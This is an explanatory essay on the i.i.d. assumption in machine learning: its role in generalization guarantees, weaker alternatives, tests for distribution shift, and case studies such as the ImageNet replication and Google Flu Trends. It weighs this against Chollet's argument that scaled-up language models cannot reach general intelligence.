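# The i.i.d. assumption in machine learning, and whether it limits general intelligence

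## The assumption and the argument built on it

Machine learning means building a computer program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. Most of the theory that explains why this works assumes that each example is drawn independently from a single fixed source, and that the cases the program meets in use come from that source too. This is the i.i.d. assumption, short for "independent and identically distributed". Some researchers argue that because the world keeps changing, a system that depends on a fixed source of cases cannot be generally intelligent.

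### A classifier of car photographs

Suppose a company wants a program that names the car in a photograph. Nobody knows how to write rules that lead from millions of pixels to "Fiat Punto", but anyone can collect photographs and pay people to label them. The neural networks textbook *Alice's Adventures in a differentiable wonderland* (Scardapane, 2024) uses this task to explain what a dataset has to be like. Each photograph is an input, x, and the correct name is its label, y. The model is a function, f, that turns the pixels into a name. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights.

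A loss function scores each answer. The simplest gives 0 for a right name and 1 for a wrong one, though some mistakes can cost far more than others. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, has the example of a fire alarm: a missed fire costs the owner a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, a false call to the fire brigade 2,000. Training means adjusting the weights until the average loss on the labelled photographs is low. (In practice engineers train with a smoother loss than the 0-or-1 kind, because the training procedure needs to see small improvements.)

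A low loss on the training photographs is little evidence that a program will work on new ones. Scardapane describes a look-up table that stores every training photograph with its label and gives some default answer to everything else. Its training loss is zero, but it is useless. Developers therefore hold out a test set, a batch of labelled photographs not used in training, and measure the loss there. They must also keep the test set out of every decision, because if a developer tries two programs on it and keeps the better one, the winner's score will tend to overstate how well it performs. Seldin compares this to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. With enough poor archers, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck.

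The test set is still only a sample, and the company cares about photographs in general. To give "in general" a meaning, the theory supposes a distribution, P: a rule that gives each possible case, here a photograph together with its right label, its probability of turning up. Nobody can write P down for photographs of cars. The theory only needs it to exist and to stay put. The risk of a model is then its average loss over everything that P can produce, with likely cases counting for more:

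R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P

Here ℓ is the loss and E stands for the average. Nobody can compute this number either, since that would mean labelling every possible photograph, so developers estimate it with the average loss on the n photographs of the test set:

(1/n) × [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

Under the i.i.d. assumption, theorems bound how far apart the two figures are likely to be.

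A model's risk depends on the distribution of its inputs as well as on the model itself. Suppose a classifier gets 2% of daylight photographs wrong and 20% of night photographs wrong. If nine photographs in ten show a car in daylight and the rest are taken at night, its risk is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.038, or just under 4%. At a car park where half the photographs are taken after dark, the same classifier with the same weights would have a risk of 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.11, nearly three times as high.

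Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are trained the same way on a much larger scale. The input is a stretch of text and the label is whatever comes next, so the labels come from the text itself. Developers call this stage pre-training because they usually train the model further afterwards.

### The two halves of i.i.d.

Let D be a training set of n labelled photographs. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, writes the assumption as a product, which in the present notation is:

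p(D) = P(x₁, y₁) × P(x₂, y₂) × … × P(xₙ, yₙ)

The probability of getting the whole collection is the product of its members' probabilities. This holds only if the draws are independent, meaning that knowing one photograph does not change the odds for any other. Every factor uses the same distribution P, which is the "identically distributed" part.

Data collected over a long time may not be identically distributed. Scardapane points out that photographs of cars from a short period satisfy this assumption, but a collection spanning several decades does not, because car designs change. Photographs from 1985 and 2025 come from different distributions, so the formula would need a P₁ and a P₂, although the draws could still be independent.

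*From Gaussian processes to feature learning* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives repeated samples as its example of a failure of independence. This would happen if a photographer took a burst of ten shots of every car she passed. Each picture, considered alone, may follow P. But after a picture of a red Fiat, the next is almost certainly of the same red Fiat, and a thousand photographs carry closer to the information of a hundred. If the developer then splits the photographs at random, near-copies of the test photographs end up in the training set, and even a look-up table that allows for slight differences between images will score well. Seldin notes that when training data depend on each other, the average loss on the sample may approach the risk more slowly than the theorems guarantee, or may never approach it.

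Scardapane illustrates independence with a different example, photographs taken near a Tesla dealership. Those photographs might be independent of each other, but they contain too many Teslas, so their distribution differs from that of the images the program will process elsewhere.

That adds a condition missing from the product formula, which covers only the training set. Cho writes q for the distribution in use and calls q = p the key assumption. It requires that the same sorts of input turn up as often in use as in training, and that each input have the same right answer (or the same odds of each answer, where the answer is uncertain). *Prospective Learning* (Future Learning Collective, 2022) states the requirement in terms of time, as P_t = P for every t, where P_t is the distribution at time t. In machine learning, "the i.i.d. assumption" usually means independent draws from one distribution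 that also applies to the cases met in use.

How well the i.i.d. assumption fits depends on the task. Cho suggests that a fixed camera identifying birds in a forest comes close to meeting it, because over a short period, seeing one bird gives little information about the next. A program that forecasts share prices does not come close once its owner trades on the forecasts, because each success or failure affects which share the owner looks at next. Chatbots have a similar problem. As *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out, a chatbot's earlier replies become part of the input to its later ones.

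Researchers call a case in distribution if it is likely under the distribution that produced the training data, and out of distribution if it is unlikely or impossible there. A case can be new to the classifier and still be in distribution, as nearly all the photographs in the test set are. The border is fairly easy to find for the car classifier, where a photograph of a toad is out of distribution. It is much harder to find for a language model, and Scardapane remarks that the training data is so broad that it becomes unclear even which tasks are in distribution.

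### Narrow systems and general intelligence

The car classifier is a narrow system because it does only one thing. It cannot, for example, identify what a lorry is carrying. A system trained for a few related tasks is also narrow. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that Morris and colleagues draw a similar distinction between narrow systems, which perform clearly scoped tasks such as predicting the structure of proteins, and general ones, which also do things like learning new skills. The survey adds that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think two categories are too few and propose five levels of generality, the highest of which is the full range of human cognitive tasks.

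There is no agreed definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts existing definitions into four families and finds none of them workable alone. The definitions disagree about what to measure, which matters a good deal here. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and checks for it with the kinds of tests psychologists give people. In 2019, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects his definition, along with several others, arguing that even human cognition is general only in a limited sense.

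A machine that had practised every task on a very long list might qualify as generally intelligent under a definition by breadth, but not necessarily under Chollet's, because the practice could account for all of its skill. The argument from i.i.d. depends on a definition like Chollet's, in which general intelligence is the ability to become competent at a wide range of tasks, including ones for which the system has had no preparation.

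### The argument

In June 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, interviewed Chollet about why he expected large language models to fall short of general intelligence. Chollet had created a test called ARC, made of small visual puzzles that a memorised answer should not help to solve. His reasoning runs through the whole conversation and he does not number its steps. Put in order, it comes to this:

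1. A learned system is reliable only on cases from its training distribution.
2. Life does not come from a fixed distribution.
3. General intelligence must be reliable in life.
4. So enlarging such systems does not produce general intelligence.

The claim about reliability rests on Chollet's view of a language model as a curve fitted to a distribution of data, in effect a large memory of solution patterns that the model retrieves and reapplies. A bigger model trained on more text holds more patterns. He grants that this makes it more skilful and more useful, but not more intelligent in his sense of the word, because it still lacks a pattern for a task that is really new.

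On the second step, he told Patel that "you can never pre-train on everything that you might see at test time", and he gave two reasons that are easy to confuse. The first is that the space of possible tasks is infinite, so millions of practised tasks cover roughly none of it. The second is that the world changes every day. Only the second reason involves a change in the distribution, because a fixed distribution can also keep producing cases that nobody has seen. He also argued from evolution that animals in a static world would not need intelligence.

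The third step comes from Chollet's definition of general intelligence as the ability to take on any problem and master it quickly from very little data. In his view, people need this ability because every day they face many things that nothing prepared them for.

Chollet's conclusion covers only systems that get their competence from a training distribution and then stop learning, which is what "such systems" means in step 4. He expected further gains from larger models as tools for automation, and he was also interested in systems that adjust their weights to the puzzle in front of them, unlike the usual language model, whose weights are fixed after training. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go much further. They too start from the requirement that training, test and use share one distribution. They argue that human intelligence and its surroundings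 are non-ergodic, which means roughly that what one observes along a single history depends on where that history began and what has happened in it, so no sample of the past can represent the future. They conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible by any method, because nobody could obtain the mathematical models it would require.

Two years before the interview, the Future Learning Collective made a related but broader complaint, that research on both natural and artificial intelligence generally assumes a future that resembles the past. A typical learner sees pictures of objects with their names, and then names more pictures of the same objects. The group argued that true intelligence lies in coping with objects and goals that the learner has not met before. It conceded that the same-distribution assumption covers a wide variety of applied tasks, but called it "grossly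 inadequate" for many real problems. It proposed a different theory of learning, directed at the future, and did not claim that machines could never satisfy it.

Each step leaves room for denial, and Patel tried several of the openings.

- **Reliability only in distribution.** One could hold that training sometimes gives a model a rule, or even a way of learning, that works well beyond the cases it came from. Patel's example was Gemini 1.5, a Google model that could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after receiving a grammar book and a dictionary as input.
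- **No fixed distribution for life.** One could reply that events which look unprecedented close up are mostly variations on a stable pattern. Or the training data might be so broad that what is new to a person is in distribution for the model.
- **Reliability in life as a requirement.** People count as generally intelligent, and they often fail at unfamiliar things and need years of schooling and drill. A defender of language models could ask for that standard and no higher one.
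- **The step to enlarged systems.** Someone could accept everything before it and still deny that a much larger model remains a system of the same kind. Patel's own claim was that pre-training bigger and bigger models gives them the capacity to pick up new tasks efficiently.

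## What the i.i.d. assumption guarantees

Suppose the company tests its finished car classifier on n labelled photographs not used in training, and the classifier gets 4% of them wrong. Nobody can observe its risk under the distribution P. But if the i.i.d. assumption holds, an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far apart the risk and the measured error rate are likely to be, whatever P is.

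### One fixed classifier

For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality is:

Pr( |sample error − risk| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Here ε is a margin of the company's choosing, and the probability concerns the luck of the draw. Imagine a great many companies testing the same classifier, each on its own n photographs from P. The right-hand side caps the share of them whose sample error is off by ε or more. Setting it to 5% and solving for the margin gives:

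ε = √( ln(2/0.05) / 2n )

With n = 10,000, the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. The company can say that the risk lies between 2.6% and 5.4%, unless it drew one of the misleading test sets that turn up at most one time in twenty. Halving the margin takes four times as many photographs. The margin does not depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels.

Seldin gives the full proof, which uses independence and identical distribution at different steps. The excess is the amount by which the total loss on the n photographs exceeds its expected value. We want to know how likely the excess is to reach nε.

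1. For any positive number λ, the excess reaches nε exactly when exp(λ × excess) reaches exp(λnε).
2. A quantity that is never negative reaches a level t with probability at most its average divided by t (Markov's inequality). So the probability is at most the average of exp(λ × excess), divided by exp(λnε).
3. The excess is a sum with one term per photograph, so its exponential is a product with one factor per photograph. **If the photographs are independent, the average of this product equals the product of the averages.**
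4. Each factor has an average of at most exp(λ²/8), because a single loss cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. The product is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8).
5. The choice λ = 4ε makes the bound as small as possible, and it comes out at exp(−2nε²). The same reasoning covers a sample error that is too low, hence the factor of 2.

Only step 3 uses independence, and Seldin warns that the proof breaks down there without it. None of the five steps uses identical distribution, so they show only that the sample error is probably close to the average of the n expected losses, which could all differ. If every test photograph came from P, each expected loss equals the risk under P, and so does their average. If the photographs the finished product is used on also come from P, that risk is also the product's expected error rate.

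### Choosing among many classifiers

The calculation assumes that the company settled on its classifier before looking at the test set. If it compares several candidates and keeps the winner, it needs a second tool, the union bound: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. To be 95% confident about M candidates at once, the company can allow each of them a failure probability of 5%/M, which changes the margin to:

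ε = √( ln(2M/0.05) / 2n )

For a million candidates and 10,000 photographs, the margin is about 3.0 points. For a trillion candidates it rises only to 4.0, because the margin depends on M only through its logarithm. With a million candidates, every estimate is within about 3.0 points of the true risk, so the candidate with the lowest sample error has a risk at most about 6 points above that of the best candidate.

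This result applies to learning if the candidates are all the rules that a training procedure can choose from and the sample is the training set. With enough examples for the number of candidates, the rule that does best in training will do nearly as well as any of them on new cases. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed this idea in the Soviet Union from the 1960s, and in 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed the framework now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In its common modern form, a class of predictors is PAC learnable if there is a procedure that, for any ε and δ above zero and given enough examples, returns with probability at least 1 − δ a predictor whose risk is within ε of the best in the class. The number of examples needed may depend on ε and δ, but not on P. The guarantee holds for every distribution P, provided that the training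 examples and the later cases are both drawn from it.

A network's weights can vary continuously, so it has infinitely many candidate rules and the formula with M is useless. Vapnik and Chervonenkis noticed that most of these candidates are indistinguishable on a finite sample, so the union bound can be applied to the different labellings of the sample instead of to the rules. For example, the rule "call it a night photograph if its brightness is below t" has infinitely many versions, one for each value of t, but on n photographs of different brightness they produce only n + 1 different labellings. The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way, which is 1 for the brightness rules. If the VC dimension is finite, the number of labellings grows slowly enough with n for the margin to shrink towards zero.

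The i.i.d. assumption is not enough to make learning possible, because the class of prediction rules must also be limited in some way. In an example of Seldin's, the task is to predict from a student's identity number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. The sample consists of n i.i.d. draws from 2n students, and the class contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to the identity numbers. Some rule in the class will fit the sample perfectly, but its predictions for students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the total, are no better than guesses, so its risk is at least 25%.

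Large neural networks pose the same problem. Seldin remarks that with billions of parameters, the amount of selection may easily exceed what the data can control. The most useful bound for a developer is then the one for the held-out test set, where M is the number of finished models tried on it, not the number of possible weight settings. But when many research groups try their methods on one public dataset and publish the best results, M should include every group's attempts. If people design new methods after seeing the old scores, a valid guarantee needs fresh data. Seldin judges that many popular public datasets are heavily overfitted in this way.

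### Breaking each half

Suppose the 10,000 test photographs are 100 near-copies of each of 100 scenes. If the classifier gets one shot of a scene right, it will almost always get the other 99 right too. Step 3 fails for photographs of the same scene, but the scenes themselves are still independent, so one can apply the inequality to the 100 scene averages. The margin is then nearly 14 points. A developer who puts n = 10,000 into the formula will report an error of 4% with a margin of 1.4 points, about a tenth of the margin the data support. If all 10,000 photographs are copies of a single one, the sample error is either 0% or 100%, and adding more copies does not bring it closer to the risk.

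Dependence can also be harmless. If the company draws its test photographs at random from an archive of 50,000 and never takes the same one twice, the draws depend on each other, because each one removes a photograph from the archive. Hoeffding proved that his bound still holds in this case, with the archive's average error in place of the risk. A run of difficult photographs leaves a larger share of easier ones in the archive, so later draws tend to pull the sample average back.

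Identical distribution fails for the classifier with a risk of 3.8% on mostly daylight photographs and 11% at the car park. If the company tests it on a million photographs from the daylight mix, the margin around 3.8% will shrink to 0.14 points, but this only makes the company more confident in a number that does not apply to the car park. A system can also cause the mismatch itself. In Seldin's example, a program predicts congestion on a network link, and its predictions no longer hold once operators use them to reroute the traffic.

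In each case the company loses the guarantee, but the classifier may still work. At a car park that closes at sunset, the same classifier would have only its daylight error rate of 2%, which is lower than its error rate on the test set. Hoeffding's inequality and PAC learning give only a sufficient condition for reliability, so they do not establish the first step of Chollet's argument, that a learned system is reliable *only* on cases from its training distribution. Whether a learned system fails on other cases depends on the system and on how the cases differ from its training distribution.

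### Weaker assumptions

Doubts about the assumption are much older than machine learning. Jacob Bernoulli used it to state the first law of large numbers, and Leibniz objected in letters to him that causes do not remain constant, so probabilities do not either (Vovk, 2025, *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*). Vovk, who has worked on these questions since he was a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, says he is still unsure whether i.i.d. is a good place to start. Some guarantees still hold under each of several weaker assumptions.

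The mildest way to weaken the i.i.d. assumption is to require only that the data be **exchangeable**, meaning that every ordering of the same cases has the same probability. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time, and someone draws one at random and flips it repeatedly. Before the first flip, each flip has a 50% chance of heads, so the flips are identically distributed. They are not independent, because a head makes it more likely that the coin is the one biased towards heads, which raises the chance of heads on the next flip to 68%. They are still exchangeable, so two heads and a tail, for example, have the same 8% probability in each of their three possible orders.

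De Finetti's theorem shows that every infinite exchangeable sequence can be generated by picking a distribution Q at random and then drawing i.i.d. from it forever. The learner may not know Q, but it may not know the distribution under the i.i.d. assumption either. Hoeffding's inequality therefore still applies, with the risk taken under the Q that was drawn. Vovk regards exchangeability and the i.i.d. assumption as essentially the same for infinite sequences, since any test that rejects one rejects the other.

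The two conditions are not equivalent for finite sequences. Drawing photographs from the archive without repeats is exchangeable, because any order of the same photographs is equally likely. But no choice of Q reproduces it, because i.i.d. draws from a finite archive can repeat a photograph.

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that requires only exchangeability. Instead of one name, the program returns a set of names that should contain the right one, say, 95% of the time. It uses a score for how strange a photograph looks with a given name, such as one minus the probability that the classifier gives to that name. Suppose the company has 999 correctly labelled photographs that it did not use in training. When a new photograph arrives, the program tries each possible name in turn, computes the score and ranks it among the scores of the other 999. It discards a name if its score is among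 the 50 highest of the 1,000, and returns the names that are left.

To prove this, suppose the program is trying the correct name. The new photograph is then one of 1,000 correctly labelled photographs. If these are exchangeable and there are no ties, it is equally likely to hold any rank of strangeness among them. It has a 50/1,000 chance of being among the 50 strangest, so the program discards the right answer 5% of the time. This holds even if the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier leaves long lists such as "Punto, Panda, Polo or Clio" where a better one would leave a single name. The 95% is also an average over all photographs, and the rate might be much lower for night photographs.

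Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman proved that assuming i.i.d. instead of exchangeability has only a limited benefit. In Vovk's more practical restatement of their result, one can turn any method of this kind that is valid for i.i.d. data into a conformal one without losing much precision.

In a **stationary** process, the probability of a pattern can depend on the order of its outcomes but not on when it occurs. Suppose each day in a town is sunny or rainy, with a 90% chance of the same weather as the day before. Two sunny days followed by two rainy ones have a probability of about 4%, while sun, rain, sun, rain has a probability of 0.05%. The sequence is therefore not exchangeable, and the argument from ranks no longer applies. It is still stationary, because any four-day pattern is as likely in one year as in another.

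A stationary process is **ergodic** if the average along almost every history converges to the average over P. The town's weather is ergodic, since its share of sunny days approaches one half whatever the first day was like. The bent coin is stationary but not ergodic, because its record settles at 80% or 20%, never at the 50% that held before the draw. For the car company, ergodicity means that the average error on test photographs converges to the risk as the number of photographs grows, but it does not guarantee how quickly.

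Landgrebe and Smith based their case against artificial general intelligence on human life being non-ergodic. Non-ergodicity in the mathematical sense is not enough to support their conclusion. The bent coin is non-ergodic too, but anyone who has watched it for a thousand flips knows its future odds quite well. They do not know what another coin from the bag would have done, but that matters only for carrying conclusions over from one history to another. To show that the past cannot represent the future, one has to claim that the process is not stationary, with odds that keep changing within a single history.

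No single method that works from the finite past is sure to converge on the right forecasts for every process, even if the processes are all stationary and ergodic and have only finitely many states. De Silva and colleagues (2024), who turned the Future Learning Collective's proposal into a mathematical theory, point to this known result.

To recover a margin for a given n, we need to know how fast the dependence fades. A process is **mixing** if events far apart in time are nearly independent. A strict alternation of sun and rain, with a coin flip to decide the first day, is ergodic but not mixing, because today's weather determines the weather a million days from now. In the 90% town, the correlation between two days falls by a fifth with each day between them, and after twenty days it is about 1%. For estimating the share of sunny days, 10,000 days from the town are about as informative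 as 1,100 independent ones, so the margin is three times as wide as the i.i.d. formula gives. Versions of the PAC guarantees also hold for mixing data, with n similarly reduced.

These assumptions all apply to the whole stream of cases, but some guarantees need only part of it to stay fixed. Handwriting recognition, the standard example, violates independence because a "u" nearly always follows a "q". Ryabko's *Pattern Recognition for Conditionally Independent Data* allows any sequence of letters in which each letter keeps appearing at some minimum rate. It requires only that the shape of a written letter depend solely on which letter it is, in a way that does not change over time. Many i.i.d. results carry over to this setting for methods whose error does not depend heavily on a small part of the training data.

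The resulting bound is looser than the i.i.d. one. If a text has two letters and the rarer one makes up at least a tenth of it, guaranteeing at most 5% error requires a method that achieves 0.25% under i.i.d. conditions. Ryabko also assumes that every shape has exactly one right label. Within those limits, the recogniser would keep its guarantee even if the text changed completely in subject and language, because only the relation between letters and shapes has to stay fixed.

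### Testing the assumption

De Silva and colleagues write that the i.i.d. assumption is "neither testable nor believed to be true in practice". Calling it untestable is too strong, though the claim has considerable merit.

No record can prove that data are i.i.d. A fair coin is as likely to produce perfect alternation over twenty flips as any other particular sequence, with a probability of about one in a million. The coin from the bag is an ordinary bent coin once it has been drawn, so its flips look exactly like those of any other bent coin. But a record can be strong evidence against the assumption. The most developed tests work like a gambler. As each labelled case arrives, the program computes its conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of cases so far that are at least as strange as the new one. If the data are exchangeable, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are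 independent of each other, so nobody can expect to profit by betting on them at fair odds. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the values are uneven.

Ville's inequality caps the probability that the gambler's capital ever reaches C at 1/C. So a capital of 100 is enough to reject exchangeability at the 1% level, as *ICM Ensemble with Novel Betting Functions for Concept Drift* (2024) explains. The test can run for as long as the system does, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents it as a way to notice distribution shift after deployment. Rejecting exchangeability also means rejecting i.i.d., because, as *Betting on Moments* (2026) points out, data that violate exchangeability must violate i.i.d. too.

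Which changes such a test detects depends on the strangeness score. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) simulated pairs of numbers, x and y, in which the best guess for y is half of x. After 10,000 pairs, he moved the averages of both from 0 to 2. The gambler's capital passed 10^255, a very clear rejection. He then repeated the experiment with a far larger change, moving the average of x to 20 and that of y to 10. On a plot, the old and new pairs form two separate clusters, but the capital never grew.

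The test missed the second change because its score measured only how well y agreed with x. That change preserved the rule that y is about half of x, so every new pair looked as normal as the old ones. For the same reason, the predictions of y that the test was monitoring stayed valid, and their intervals stayed as narrow as before. Someone who cared about x itself would need a different score, and Hallberg Szabadváry shows that one based on distance from the old average catches the change. He cautions that nobody has a general account of which changes a given score will miss, and that an adversary who knew the score might be able to design a change that it would miss.

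Tests on a complete dataset have a related weakness. *A General Test for Independent and Identically Distributed Hypothesis* (2025) reports that few check for general departures from i.i.d. The paper proposes a test that makes few assumptions about the population, and describes the subject as far from well researched.

Developers usually shuffle their data before splitting off a test set, which can hide a violation of the i.i.d. assumption that a simple check would reveal. Shuffling makes the training and test photographs exchangeable, even if the originals span forty years of car design, so a good test score doesn't show whether the designs were changing. For data collected over time, such as product reviews, Seldin suggests keeping the order, training on the earlier reviews and testing on the later ones. If the error is higher on the later reviews, something may well have changed.

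The betting tests described here also need the correct label for each new case, and a company that sells a car classifier seldom learns which cars were in its customers' photographs. Even with labels, the tests can detect a change only after it has happened. Users rely on the assumption holding for future cases, which no test can examine. De Silva and colleagues are right if this is what they mean by "not testable".

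This affects the two sides of Chollet's second step unequally. Finding a change in the records might show that life does not come from a fixed distribution. But failing to detect one does not show that life's changes are only variations on a stable pattern, so anyone who makes that reply has to give a reason why the pattern should continue.

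## How the future can differ from the training data

The probability of a labelled case, an input x with its answer y, is the product of two parts: P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x). P(x) is the probability of the input, and P(y|x) is the probability of the answer given that input. If the cases a system is used on no longer follow the training distribution, at least one of these parts has changed.

How much performance a system loses when the data distribution changes depends on which part of the distribution changed and on what the system had learned from the old data. Measured losses vary more than Zhang, Liu and Suen (2020) suggested in *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition*, where they warned that even a small mismatch between training and use will cause a significant loss of performance.

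### The mix of inputs changes

A classifier's overall error rate depends on its mix of inputs. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of daylight photographs and 40% of night photographs wrong. Its overall error rate is 8.5% when 90% of the photographs are taken in daylight, but 22.5% for a new customer whose photographs are split evenly between day and night.

The classifier is the same, and so is the right name for every photograph. This is a **covariate shift**: P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. (Statisticians call the inputs covariates.)

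A company that knows the new mix of photographs can calculate the 22.5% error rate from its old test set by **importance weighting**. It counts each old photograph Q(x)/P(x) times, where P is the old distribution and Q is the distribution in use. A daylight photograph counts 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times and a night photograph 0.5/0.1 = 5 times. Of 10,000 test photographs, the 9,000 daylight ones contain 450 errors and the 1,000 night ones contain 400. The weighted total is 450 × 0.56 + 400 × 5, or about 2,250 errors, which is 22.5% of 10,000. Engineers can apply the same weights to the losses during training, so that errors on night photographs count more.

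The price is precision, because half of the estimate now rests on only 1,000 photographs. To find how many equally weighted photographs would be as informative, one divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights:

10,000² / (9,000 × 0.56² + 1,000 × 5²) ≈ 3,600

With 3,600 photographs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the full 10,000. The margin widens steeply as night photographs get rarer. If the test set held only ten of them, each would count 500 times, and the full 10,000 photographs would give only about as much precision as 40 equally weighted ones.

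If the old data has no night photographs, the weight is 0.5 divided by zero, and there is nothing to apply it to. The classifier may still do well at night if what it learned about the shapes of cars carries over to dark pictures, but the company will have to collect some night photographs to find out.

In a **label shift**, the share of each answer, P(y), changes, but the inputs that go with each answer, P(x|y), do not. There are more Teslas near a Tesla dealership, but they look the same as Teslas elsewhere. The shift changes P(y|x) for unclear pictures. Suppose a blurred photograph fits a Tesla and a Kia equally well. If the training data held nine Kias for every Tesla, the best guess is "Kia", with 90% confidence. At the dealership, with nine Teslas for every Kia, the best guess is "Tesla". Reweighting works here too, with each answer's weight equal to its new share divided by its old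 share.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known measurement of a changed mix. It describes a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs on which image classifiers competed for years. To keep the mix the same, the researchers took 10,000 new photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and had paid annotators check them under the original instructions. They tested a decade's worth of classifiers on both sets, and every one did worse on the new set, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% correct, and the best model of the time fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. By a more lenient measure, which accepts the right name anywhere among five guesses, the best model's drop equalled about five years of progress.

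The drop in accuracy seems to have come from the choice of photographs, since Recht and colleagues recovered the old accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate pictures. With 10,000 photographs, chance could explain only about one percentage point of the drop. Long reuse of the old test set doesn't appear to explain it either. It should have hurt the newest models most, because they had gone through the most selection, but they lost slightly less than the older ones.

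*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced how harder pictures had got into the new test set. Recht's team had matched old and new pictures on the share of annotators who agreed that a picture showed the thing named, but they had asked only about ten people per picture. Because the pool of candidates held many doubtful pictures, one that scored seven out of ten was quite likely to be a worse picture that had been lucky. With 40 annotators per picture, average agreement was 85.2% for the old test set and 80.7% for the new one. Recht's team had been careful but had not noticed this bias, which accounted for about eight points of the 11.7-point drop in the classifiers' accuracy and left 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, unexplained.

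The classifiers' ranking also stayed almost the same. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how widely this holds. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, tested each on data from its training distribution and on shifted data, and plotted one accuracy against the other. On suitably stretched axes, the points often fell close to a straight line. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet and 0.984 for satellite images, where models trained on images from 2002 to 2013 were tested on images from 2016 to 2018. Training for longer, or on more data of the same kind, moved a model along the line but not off it. In such cases, one can forecast how much accuracy a model will lose from how much other models lost.

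*CNS-Bench* (2025), a later test of image classifiers, fits this pattern. Larger models lost less accuracy as the images were gradually disturbed more, which the paper attributes to their higher accuracy on ordinary images rather than to their size.

The worst exception was a set of tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models that recognised tumours with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on the new hospital's slides. The slides differed mainly in how the hospitals stained and scanned them.

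Accuracy fell predictably under most of the shifts that Miller and colleagues tried. This is evidence against reading Chollet's first step as a sudden collapse at the edge of the training distribution. Accuracy can still collapse, as it did on the tissue slides, where a good score on the old data did not predict the drop.

### The rule changes

In a **concept shift**, P(y|x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. Suppose the car company's training data labels the Grande Punto as "Punto", but its customers now want it listed as a separate car. If 6% of the photographs show Grande Puntos, a classifier that never made a mistake now has an error rate of 6%. Adding more of the old photographs or reweighting them will not help, because their labels follow the old rule, so the company needs photographs with the new labels.

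Clean examples are scarce because the inputs usually change at the same time, but Google Flu Trends comes fairly close. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. It used web searches to produce estimates a week or two before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official figures. According to the review *Social media*, Google compared 50 million common search queries with the CDC's record, kept the 45 that matched best and fitted a linear model to them. Early reports put its accuracy at 97%.

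With so many candidates and so short a record, some queries were bound to match for the wrong reasons. Searches about high school basketball tracked the flu because both peak in winter. Google's engineers removed the odd queries they noticed, but the model still partly tracked winter rather than flu. When the H1N1 pandemic arrived out of season in 2009, the model missed its first wave in the United States. Google then recalibrated the model. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that in the 2012–13 season it greatly overestimated the size of the epidemic and put the peak three weeks late.

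*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) made the case famous. According to BigDATAwire's (2014) summary of the findings, Google's flu estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and three-week-old CDC figures were a better guide to current flu levels. *Mistaken Analysis* (Lazer, 2014) attributes the errors partly to Google's assumption that the relationship between flu searches and flu stayed constant, even while the search technology was changing. Heavy news coverage also led people who were not ill to search for flu. As a result, the same number of searches, x, now corresponded to fewer patients, y.

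Lazer and colleagues thought that the system "could have largely healed itself" with information that was already available. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. A more recent study, *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, calls the tool's bad reputation "probably misplaced", since the best-known critique followed an unusual season in which the errors were much larger than before. That is a fair point about the typical error, but the tool failed in two unusual seasons, which is when a tool for spotting epidemics is most useful.

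Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, looked for gradual decline in model performance. They paired four standard kinds of model with each of 32 datasets from hospitals, airlines, finance and weather records, all covering several years without abrupt changes. For each of the 128 pairings, they simulated 20,000 deployments by training the model on one year of data up to a random date, then measuring its error on data from a randomly chosen later time. The models predicted well at first, but in 91% of the pairings the error grew with the model's age.

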